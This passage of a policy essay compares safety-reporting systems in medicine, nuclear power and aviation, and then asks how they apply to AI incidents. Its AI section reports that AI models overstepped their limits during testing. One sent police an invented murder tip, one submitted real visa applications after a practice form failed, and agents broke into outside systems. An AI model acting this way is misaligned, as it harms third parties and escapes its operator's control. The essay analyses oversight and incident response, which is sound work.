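Instead, they check whether an illness makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about a new drug, of which 20 concern liver failure. It has a million reports about other drugs, of which 4,000 concern liver failure. The proportional reporting ratio is then:

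(20 / 1,000) ÷ (4,000 / 1,000,000) = 5

A common rule treats this as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the difference is statistically significant. A signal is a reason to investigate, not proof of harm. The FDA also uses a method that pulls ratios based on very few reports back towards 1, because one report where the regulator expected 0.1 gives a ratio of 10 but could easily be a coincidence.

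The ratio can change even if the drug's effects don't. If a news story prompts 1,000 extra reports of headaches from the same drug, liver failure falls from 2% of the drug's reports to 1%, and the ratio falls to 2.5. Publicity about liver failure would raise the ratio.

Spontaneous reports work best when a drug causes a condition that is otherwise rare or that starts soon after a dose. They are much less useful when a drug raises the risk of a common illness, as Vioxx did, because a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

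### Searching health records

An active search avoids some of these problems because it doesn't wait for a doctor to become suspicious. In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build a system for searching the health records of at least 100 million people. That system, Sentinel, leaves the records with insurers and hospital groups. The FDA sends each of them the same program, and they return summaries. Since insurers know who took a drug as well as who fell ill, researchers can compare actual rates of illness.

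Researchers used Sentinel's pilot system to examine about 500,000 first doses of RotaTeq, one of the vaccines that replaced RotaShield, and found about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants. RotaTeq's trial had included nearly 70,000 infants, but only half had received the vaccine. At that rate, the expected number of extra cases in the trial was only about 0.5, so researchers would most likely have seen none. Officials kept the vaccine in use because its benefits far outweighed this risk.

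Comparing records can still lead to the wrong conclusion if the people who take two drugs differ in other ways. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors may have reported these cases because the drug was new, while seldom reporting the bleeding they expected from warfarin, an older drug. An early Sentinel search found less bleeding on dabigatran than on warfarin, but it adjusted little for differences between the patients. A later FDA study of about 134,000 older patients compared the drugs more carefully and found 28% more serious stomach and gut bleeding on dabigatran, though fewer strokes and deaths.

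### What hospitals copied from aviation

Hospitals began building incident reporting systems around 2000, after influential reports in the United States and Britain urged them to learn from aviation. In 2016, the safety researcher Carl Macrae argued that hospitals had copied aviation's reporting systems but neglected the more important part, the ability to investigate incidents. Airlines had spent decades learning to investigate, and used reports mainly to decide what to investigate.

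Macrae's example was British Airways, which in 1989 had 47 filing cabinets of old investigations that it could not search properly. He thought healthcare had created the same problem for itself. The national system in England and Wales asked staff to report anything that harmed a patient or could have done so, and about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents were falls. A hospital learns little from its thousandth report of an ordinary fall, and it could count falls more accurately in other ways. Many staff also had to report to their own managers, who might punish them or keep bad news from going further.

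Staff file a large number of reports, but many harmful events go unreported. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients in the government's Medicare programme.

There is also little evidence that reporting has reduced injuries. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues examined records from ten hospitals in North Carolina between 2002 and 2007, when hospitals were making a considerable effort to improve safety. They found about 25 harms per 100 admissions and no significant decline. Noel Eldridge and colleagues later found that several kinds of harm became less common in American hospitals between 2010 and 2019, but their study can't show whether incident reports contributed. Sehgal describes the impact of these systems as mixed.

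In *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 reports from primary care agreed that collecting more reports was not a good aim in itself. They saw more promise in seeking reports from particular professions or about particular problems. This is a fair defence of reporting as a research tool, and it fits Macrae's view that organisations should ask for reports on specific risks.

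### England's new reporting service and its investigators

England replaced its old national database of patient safety incidents in June 2024. The old database held about 30 million records by then, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*. Half of all incidents now reach the new service, Learn from Patient Safety Events, on the day they happen, compared with a typical delay of 20 days before.

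The service still receives far more reports than anyone could investigate. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) counts 804,069 incidents between January and March 2026. Of those with a recorded level of harm, 94.2% involved little or no physical harm. Spending ten minutes on each incident would take nearly 300 analysts working full time for the quarter.

Reporting is also uneven. Hospital trusts providing general care reported between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 days of bed use. NHS England warns that a low rate may mean staff aren't reporting incidents, and a high rate may mean they are being open about them. General practices reported only 1,554 incidents in the quarter, roughly one for every 60,000 appointments.

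England has also tried to supply the missing investigators. In 2017 it set up a national body for healthcare investigations, after an inquiry by a parliamentary committee that Macrae had advised. In 2023 this became the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which is independent of the health service. The law limits disclosure of what people tell its investigators, much as aviation rules protect witness statements. The HSSIB can require a written reply to its recommendations but can't compel anyone to carry them out.

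In 2025, a government review recommended moving the HSSIB's work to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates and inspects hospitals. The government included the plan in its Health Bill but dropped it in October 2026. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) describes objections from safety managers, who feared conflicts of interest and thought staff would be less willing to speak openly to a regulator. The United States had separated its accident investigators from its aviation regulator for similar reasons. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) confirms that the latest proposals keep the HSSIB's current legal status. The bill had reached the House of Lords by mid-November, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026).

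### Which conditions matter?

| | American nuclear power | Medicines in the United States | Healthcare in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the system | Operators of 95 reactors | Millions of doctors and patients | 205 NHS trusts and thousands of smaller providers |
| What users share | A few reactor designs | Identical products | Mainly drugs and equipment |
| Reports a year | 165 to the NRC in 2024 | About 2 million to the FDA | About 3 million |
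| Power to compel change | The NRC can close a plant | The FDA can require warnings and further studies | Regulators can act, but the HSSIB can only recommend |

Having few operators helps INPO, because chief executives can meet in one room to compare their plants. Only five US reactors needed additional inspection based on their 2025 results (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*), so the NRC can also give each of them individual attention. But drug regulators manage without this advantage, and England's 205 trusts are also few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room.

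Shared designs seem to matter more. A faulty valve or a harmful pill is likely to cause trouble wherever people use it, so one good report can protect everyone who does. A fall on one hospital ward may have little to do with the next ward's problems. Hospitals have a better chance of learning from each other when the danger comes from something they all use. For example, the cancer drug vincristine is given into a vein and is usually fatal if injected into the spine. In 2008, England's patient safety agency told hospitals to give it to adults from small bags of fluid instead of syringes, which makes that mistake much harder to make.

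An organisation's capacity to analyse reports depends on their content as well as their number. The NRC's analysts examined 24 of their 165 reports in detail. The FDA receives thousands of times as many reports, but nearly all of them name a drug, so a computer can compare them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which gets far fewer reports than the FDA, relies on experienced people to pick out the important ones. The number of reports from England's hospitals is closer to the FDA's, but many describe local circumstances that are hard to compare.

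A regulator's power to require changes is useful only if the regulator is willing to use it before the danger is certain. The FDA gained the power to require new warnings only in 2007, after it had spent more than a year negotiating with Merck over the Vioxx label. The NRC could have shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2001, but it negotiated over the shutdown date instead.

These industries differ in too many ways for a comparison to show exactly how much each condition contributes. Davis-Besse had all four conditions in 2002, but staff still missed the hole for years because they thought they knew where the boric acid came from and didn't clean the lid thoroughly enough to check.

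## Which of these lessons carry over to AI systems

Several proposals for making AI safer borrow openly from aviation. They assume that developers can detect failures, that someone will report them, that investigators can find the causes, and that corrections will reach every copy of the faulty system. A weakness at any step limits the whole process. If each step worked for 80% of the faults that reached it, only about 41% of faults (0.8^4) would be corrected everywhere.

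### Can developers detect the failures?

An AI model can do something wrong on a stranger's website without the developer or the website's owner noticing. In aviation, by contrast, airliner crashes do not go unnoticed, and a crew that narrowly misses a mountain usually finds out.

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a public website, claiming to remember seeing a person who matched the description. It did this during an automated test in which it made up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out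 submitting forms.

The website flagged the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, then stopped the test and added a check for future ones. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so this near miss is poor evidence that the filter would stop another plausible false tip.

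A model that Anthropic was testing also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and used that. The department processed none of the applications. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* dates one of them to May and the other 19 to August. NDTV Profit reports that, according to the White House, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so the first application probably went unnoticed for around four months. If Anthropic had found the first application within a few weeks, it could have prevented the rest.

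Other developers have had long delays too. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by the co-founder of a security company, says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government health portal. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Both figures run to the date of notification or confirmation, and either company may have known about its incident for much of that time. The figures therefore don't show which company is best at detecting failures.

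The delays also limit what the victims can find out. Organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, according to the same article. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip after 81 days, which would have left them nine days to save the records. Australia would have had six days, and the three companies might have had nothing left to examine.

Failures inside a developer's own service can be just as hard to detect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. This affected only 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how the system distributed requests raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On 25 August, a wrong setting on some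 servers began occasionally putting Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third fault sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation late that month, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Engineers had also made spot checks and released changes to small groups first.

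The size of the first fault helps explain why the evaluations missed it. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, its overall score falls to 79.84%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a percentage point, and Anthropic would have needed about 250,000 questions to detect that drop. In the worst hour, the score would have fallen by about three points. A test of 1,000 questions might have detected that, but only if the questions went through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

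AI companies have a great advantage in detecting failures because they can record nearly everything a model does. An airline's flight recorder stores speeds and control positions, but a developer can keep every word a model wrote and every command it ran. Once Anthropic decided to look for break-ins, it could search its past test runs within a week. But a record is useful only if someone searches it for the right thing. The visa applications and the false tip were not break-ins, and Anthropic found them about two months after that search.

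### Will anyone report them?

In aviation, a pilot who misreads a chart can report the mistake and get some protection from punishment. With AI, the people who know about a failure are usually the developer's employees, and the company normally decides whether anyone outside hears of it. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief for the AI governance research group GovAI, Zaheed Kara observes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators, rather than through existing reporting laws.

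Governments and companies are now creating or proposing several reporting schemes. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the American standards agency, separates two activities that these schemes often combine. Information sharing is a continuous exchange between developers, researchers and governments to learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority about an event that meets a set threshold. Aviation has both, since manufacturers must report certain failures to the FAA and anyone may write to NASA.

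| Scheme | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it | Near misses | Testing and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious security breach of the model | 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | No, though a report may include data on related ones | At least in some cases |
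| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model files or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only the deception | Yes, above the same threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California |
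| White House demand | Security incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | The federal government and affected parties | Not specified | Yes |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's controls | None for voluntary reports | Centres at NIST and the NSA | Yes | Yes, the main focus |
| SAFE proposal | AI security incidents | 72 hours for notifying customers | The exchange, in confidence, and affected organisations | Yes | Not specified |

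The first three are laws, and two are already in force. The European duty to report serious incidents has applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The code of practice that sets detailed deadlines is voluntary, although most leading developers have signed it. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027.

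All three set the threshold high. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A false tip and 20 incomplete forms fall far below that. According to GovAI, California officials said that even the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with each other.

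California's law comes closest to covering near misses in its clause on deception. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, even when nobody gets hurt. The clause doesn't cover deception during an evaluation meant to provoke it. The state keeps the reports out of public records but must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, which could help other developers if it contains enough detail.

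On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the tip and the visa forms, the White House announced that AI companies must report security incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. Its new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But the report that UA.News relays mentions no compliance checks or penalties. Within a week, the force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to follow.

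The next day, 16 October, three federal agencies (the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)) published ten voluntary practices. National Law Review summarises the agencies' two new definitions. In a "control incident", one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task or on human oversight. A "control near miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

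These definitions are much better for finding latent failures than a threshold based on deaths or damage. Hoefer notes that an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, and he thinks the visa applications look like a control incident. The false tip probably qualifies too. The model's instructions didn't mention forms, but the definition includes implicit limits, and few operators would want a model to send false evidence to the police.

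An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies don't treat the result as a control incident. An organisation studying why models exceed their instructions will want to separate these two faults. But developers often won't know which one occurred until they have investigated, so a company should report an incident before classifying it. The opinion article in TechRadar adds that the victim has suffered a break-in either way.

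The definitions also leave out faults in which no agent exceeds its limits. The contractor chats that ran without biological filters would not count, because a contractor who obtained dangerous help would have asked for it. The three faults of 2025 would not count either, because they made answers worse without making Claude exceed any limit. The omission is reasonable because, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies wrote the practices mainly for dangerous models in training and testing. But a developer could follow the practices fully and still report none of the faults that its customers are most likely to encounter.

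The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is an industry attempt to learn from AI failures much as safety-critical industries learn from theirs. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a draft for public comment and lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors. Participants would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would warn affected organisations, look for controls that keep failing, and publish guidance and reusable tests. Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for notifying customers. The coalition behind SAFE includes more than 120 organisations, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

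The draft cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model, though the Linux Foundation wrongly describes it as a way of analysing flight accidents. NASA mainly collects reports of less serious events, and it doesn't extend confidentiality to accidents. The difference matters because SAFE would have to decide whether a company that has harmed someone gets the same confidentiality as one that narrowly avoided doing so.

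NASA can also hide a pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands of others. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so readers could often guess which one had reported an unusual incident, even without its name. INPO had the same problem with American nuclear plants and kept its grades confidential.

### Can investigators find the cause?

After Comet airliners broke up in flight, engineers at Farnborough had to build a water tank around one to re-create the failure, and air accident investigators still have no way to rerun a dead pilot's decisions. AI researchers can restore the conversation from just before a model's mistake and run it again as many times as their budget allows. If the model makes the same mistake in one replay out of 20, about 59 replays give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Researchers can also change one sentence of the conversation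 at a time to find out which ones affect the result.

However, a replay needs more than the conversation. Under the practices of October 2026, developers should preserve the model's weights, its intermediate versions from training, the test environment, the network logs, and the actions that a safeguard blocked. They should also keep time-stamped logs that nobody can tamper with. If a company has replaced the model or deleted the environment, its researchers can only replay something similar.

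Even when investigators have the right model, they may not be able to reproduce an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 workshop where participants warned that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. The third of Anthropic's 2025 faults, for example, changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, where they withdrew the change as a precaution.

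The outside world can't be restored either. If researchers replayed the visa incident with the internet connected, they could end up filing another application. If they disconnected it, the situation would differ from the one in which the model went looking for the real form. They would have to build a copy of the State Department's website, and a model might recognise the copy as a test.

Complete records also conflict with privacy. Anthropic's rules limited when its engineers could read customers' conversations, especially ones nobody had reported, which made the faults of 2025 harder to find. According to MeriTalk, participants in the NIST workshop recognised that the prompts and outputs investigators need may contain sensitive information. Aviation has a similar problem with cockpit voice recordings, but those involve two or three pilots at work, whereas a chatbot's logs may include medical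 questions from millions of people. Developers could reduce the conflict by using an automated search to select a few conversations, then asking the users for permission to read them.

The independence of the investigators is a bigger gap. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of its break-ins and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it plans to give METR as much time as it needs. METR's access is wide but depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas the NTSB doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash, and Boeing can't choose its investigator.

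The federal practices recommend checking the evidence by having humans verify the key facts and models from a different family repeat the analysis. Anthropic relied on its own Claude models for much of its investigation. A model from another company might not share Claude's flaws, though models trained on similar data could still make similar mistakes.

### Do corrections reach every copy?

A developer that runs its models on its own servers can correct them far faster than airlines can modify a fleet, because it doesn't have to ship parts or wait for a hangar. But the 2025 faults show that correction can still take time. Anthropic had a fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September, and finished installing it on its own platform and Google's by 16 September and on Amazon's by 18 September. That took two weeks, whereas airlines got two years to strengthen the door locks on the 747.

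Fast updates can also spread faults, as happened when a routine change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. An airline that modifies one aircraft at a time may notice a bad repair before repeating it on the rest of the fleet.

The third fault shows how a correction can expose an older latent failure. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely next word sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in the software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips. Nobody knew about that fault, so an engineer who reviewed the workaround's original purpose would have found no reason to keep it. Testing the new code on every server configuration might have revealed the fault, since it appeared only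 on some of them.

Under the federal practices, developers who correct a model's behaviour should replay the incident and check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. The practices also require that a correction made during training not make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Aviation has no real equivalent of this second requirement, because a strengthened cargo door can't learn to look locked during inspections.

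If people have downloaded a model, a regulator could order its developer to release a new version, but there may be no record of who has the old one. The FAA can issue airworthiness directives partly because every aircraft has a registered owner. A directive also applies to one design, but several companies may have separately trained models with the same weakness, so fully correcting it also requires them to tell each other about it.

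### Could the methods become a ritual?

A more basic objection is that aviation's methods suit a stable technology that engineers understand. Suppose an organisation takes 160 days after release to detect, explain and correct a fault. An airliner type may stay in service for 30 years, in which case the correction covers more than 98% of its service life. If a company replaces an AI model after nine months, the correction covers only about 40% of the model's life, and the replacement may have different faults.

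Aircraft engineers can also explain a crack with well-tested physics and calculate when the next one will appear. AI researchers have no comparable theory of why a model ignores evidence or exceeds its instructions. According to this objection, companies without such a theory will copy the visible parts of aviation safety, such as forms, committees and incident databases, and learn very little. English hospitals have already collected millions of reports without enough staff to investigate them.

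The objection is partly right, but it applies mainly to faults in the models. Many recent AI incidents also involved ordinary engineering faults. Anthropic's break-ins required an internet connection that should have been closed. The false tip followed from an incomplete list of prohibited actions, and a single software setting removed the filters from the contractor chats. Replacing a model may not remove these faults, because they lie in the systems around it. Engineers understand such systems well enough to find the cause, correct it and look for the same mistake elsewhere.

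A report has less predictive value for faults in the models, but it still has some. Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness, at varying levels of severity, across its four incidents, which involved different Claude models. A tendency that appears in several models may also appear in the next one, so a test that detects it is worth keeping after the original model is no longer in use.

GovAI's seven recommendations answer the objection only if regulators adopt them together. GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. On their own, these two changes could produce far more reports than anyone could examine. If one in 100,000 of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's expanded search contained a near miss, that one company would have about 4,800 to report.

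Other recommendations would help people use the reports. Independent investigators would have to examine incidents and near misses that were serious enough, and developers would have to plan how to fix the failures. Someone would then check that the developers had carried out their plans and make sure the rest of the industry learned the lessons. A regulator that could afford only ten thorough investigations a year would probably learn more from them than from thousands of forms.

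GovAI also proposes specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways to identify which agent took an action. The Philadelphia case is a good argument for both, because the police had no way of knowing that an AI model had written to them, and only Anthropic's records could reveal it. If websites could tell which company an agent belonged to, some victims could report an incident before the developer noticed it.

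Its remaining recommendation is to test "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.

A reporting scheme has become a ritual if nothing changes because of it. Its managers could publish how many reports led to a new test or control, how long this took, and how many of the changes still worked when someone replayed the incident. NIST is not yet ready to set standards for these measures. NIST (2026) found repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI systems after release, and MeriTalk reports that the agency's plan to update its incident-response advice has no deadlines.

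### Candour and liability

Safe harbours are controversial because the most useful reports also create the most legal risk for the companies that write them. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers already knew. Other developers need those facts to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to prove negligence. A non-profit group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, in a case that OpenAI says has no merit.

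The article in National Law Review notes that the federal practices don't mention legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. It advises companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is sensible for a company, but it could keep the most useful findings from everyone else. The article also says courts will probably treat the voluntary practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If that is right, liability would also give companies a reason to keep good logs and check their controls, because a company that didn't would look careless.

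Aviation's practice of giving immunity in exchange for reports doesn't transfer directly to AI, because it mostly protects individuals. A pilot who reports a mistake risks losing a licence and has little power to change the aircraft. An AI company designs the model, runs the tests, profits from the product and decides how much to spend on safety. Giving it the same immunity would be more like excusing Boeing for the 737 MAX if it had reported the fault. The company's employees are more like pilots, and California's law protects some of them from retaliation if they warn about catastrophic risks.

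A narrower protection could cover only the company's report, much as the FAA's rules on reports to NASA do. An AI regulator could promise not to use the report against the company, while victims could still sue over the conduct using their own records. For this to be fair, victims would need to hear about the incident while those records still existed, so the protection could depend on the company notifying them within, say, ten days of discovering it. Anthropic would have met that deadline, since it told the Philadelphia police nine days after discovery, but the much longer delay before discovery would need a different remedy.
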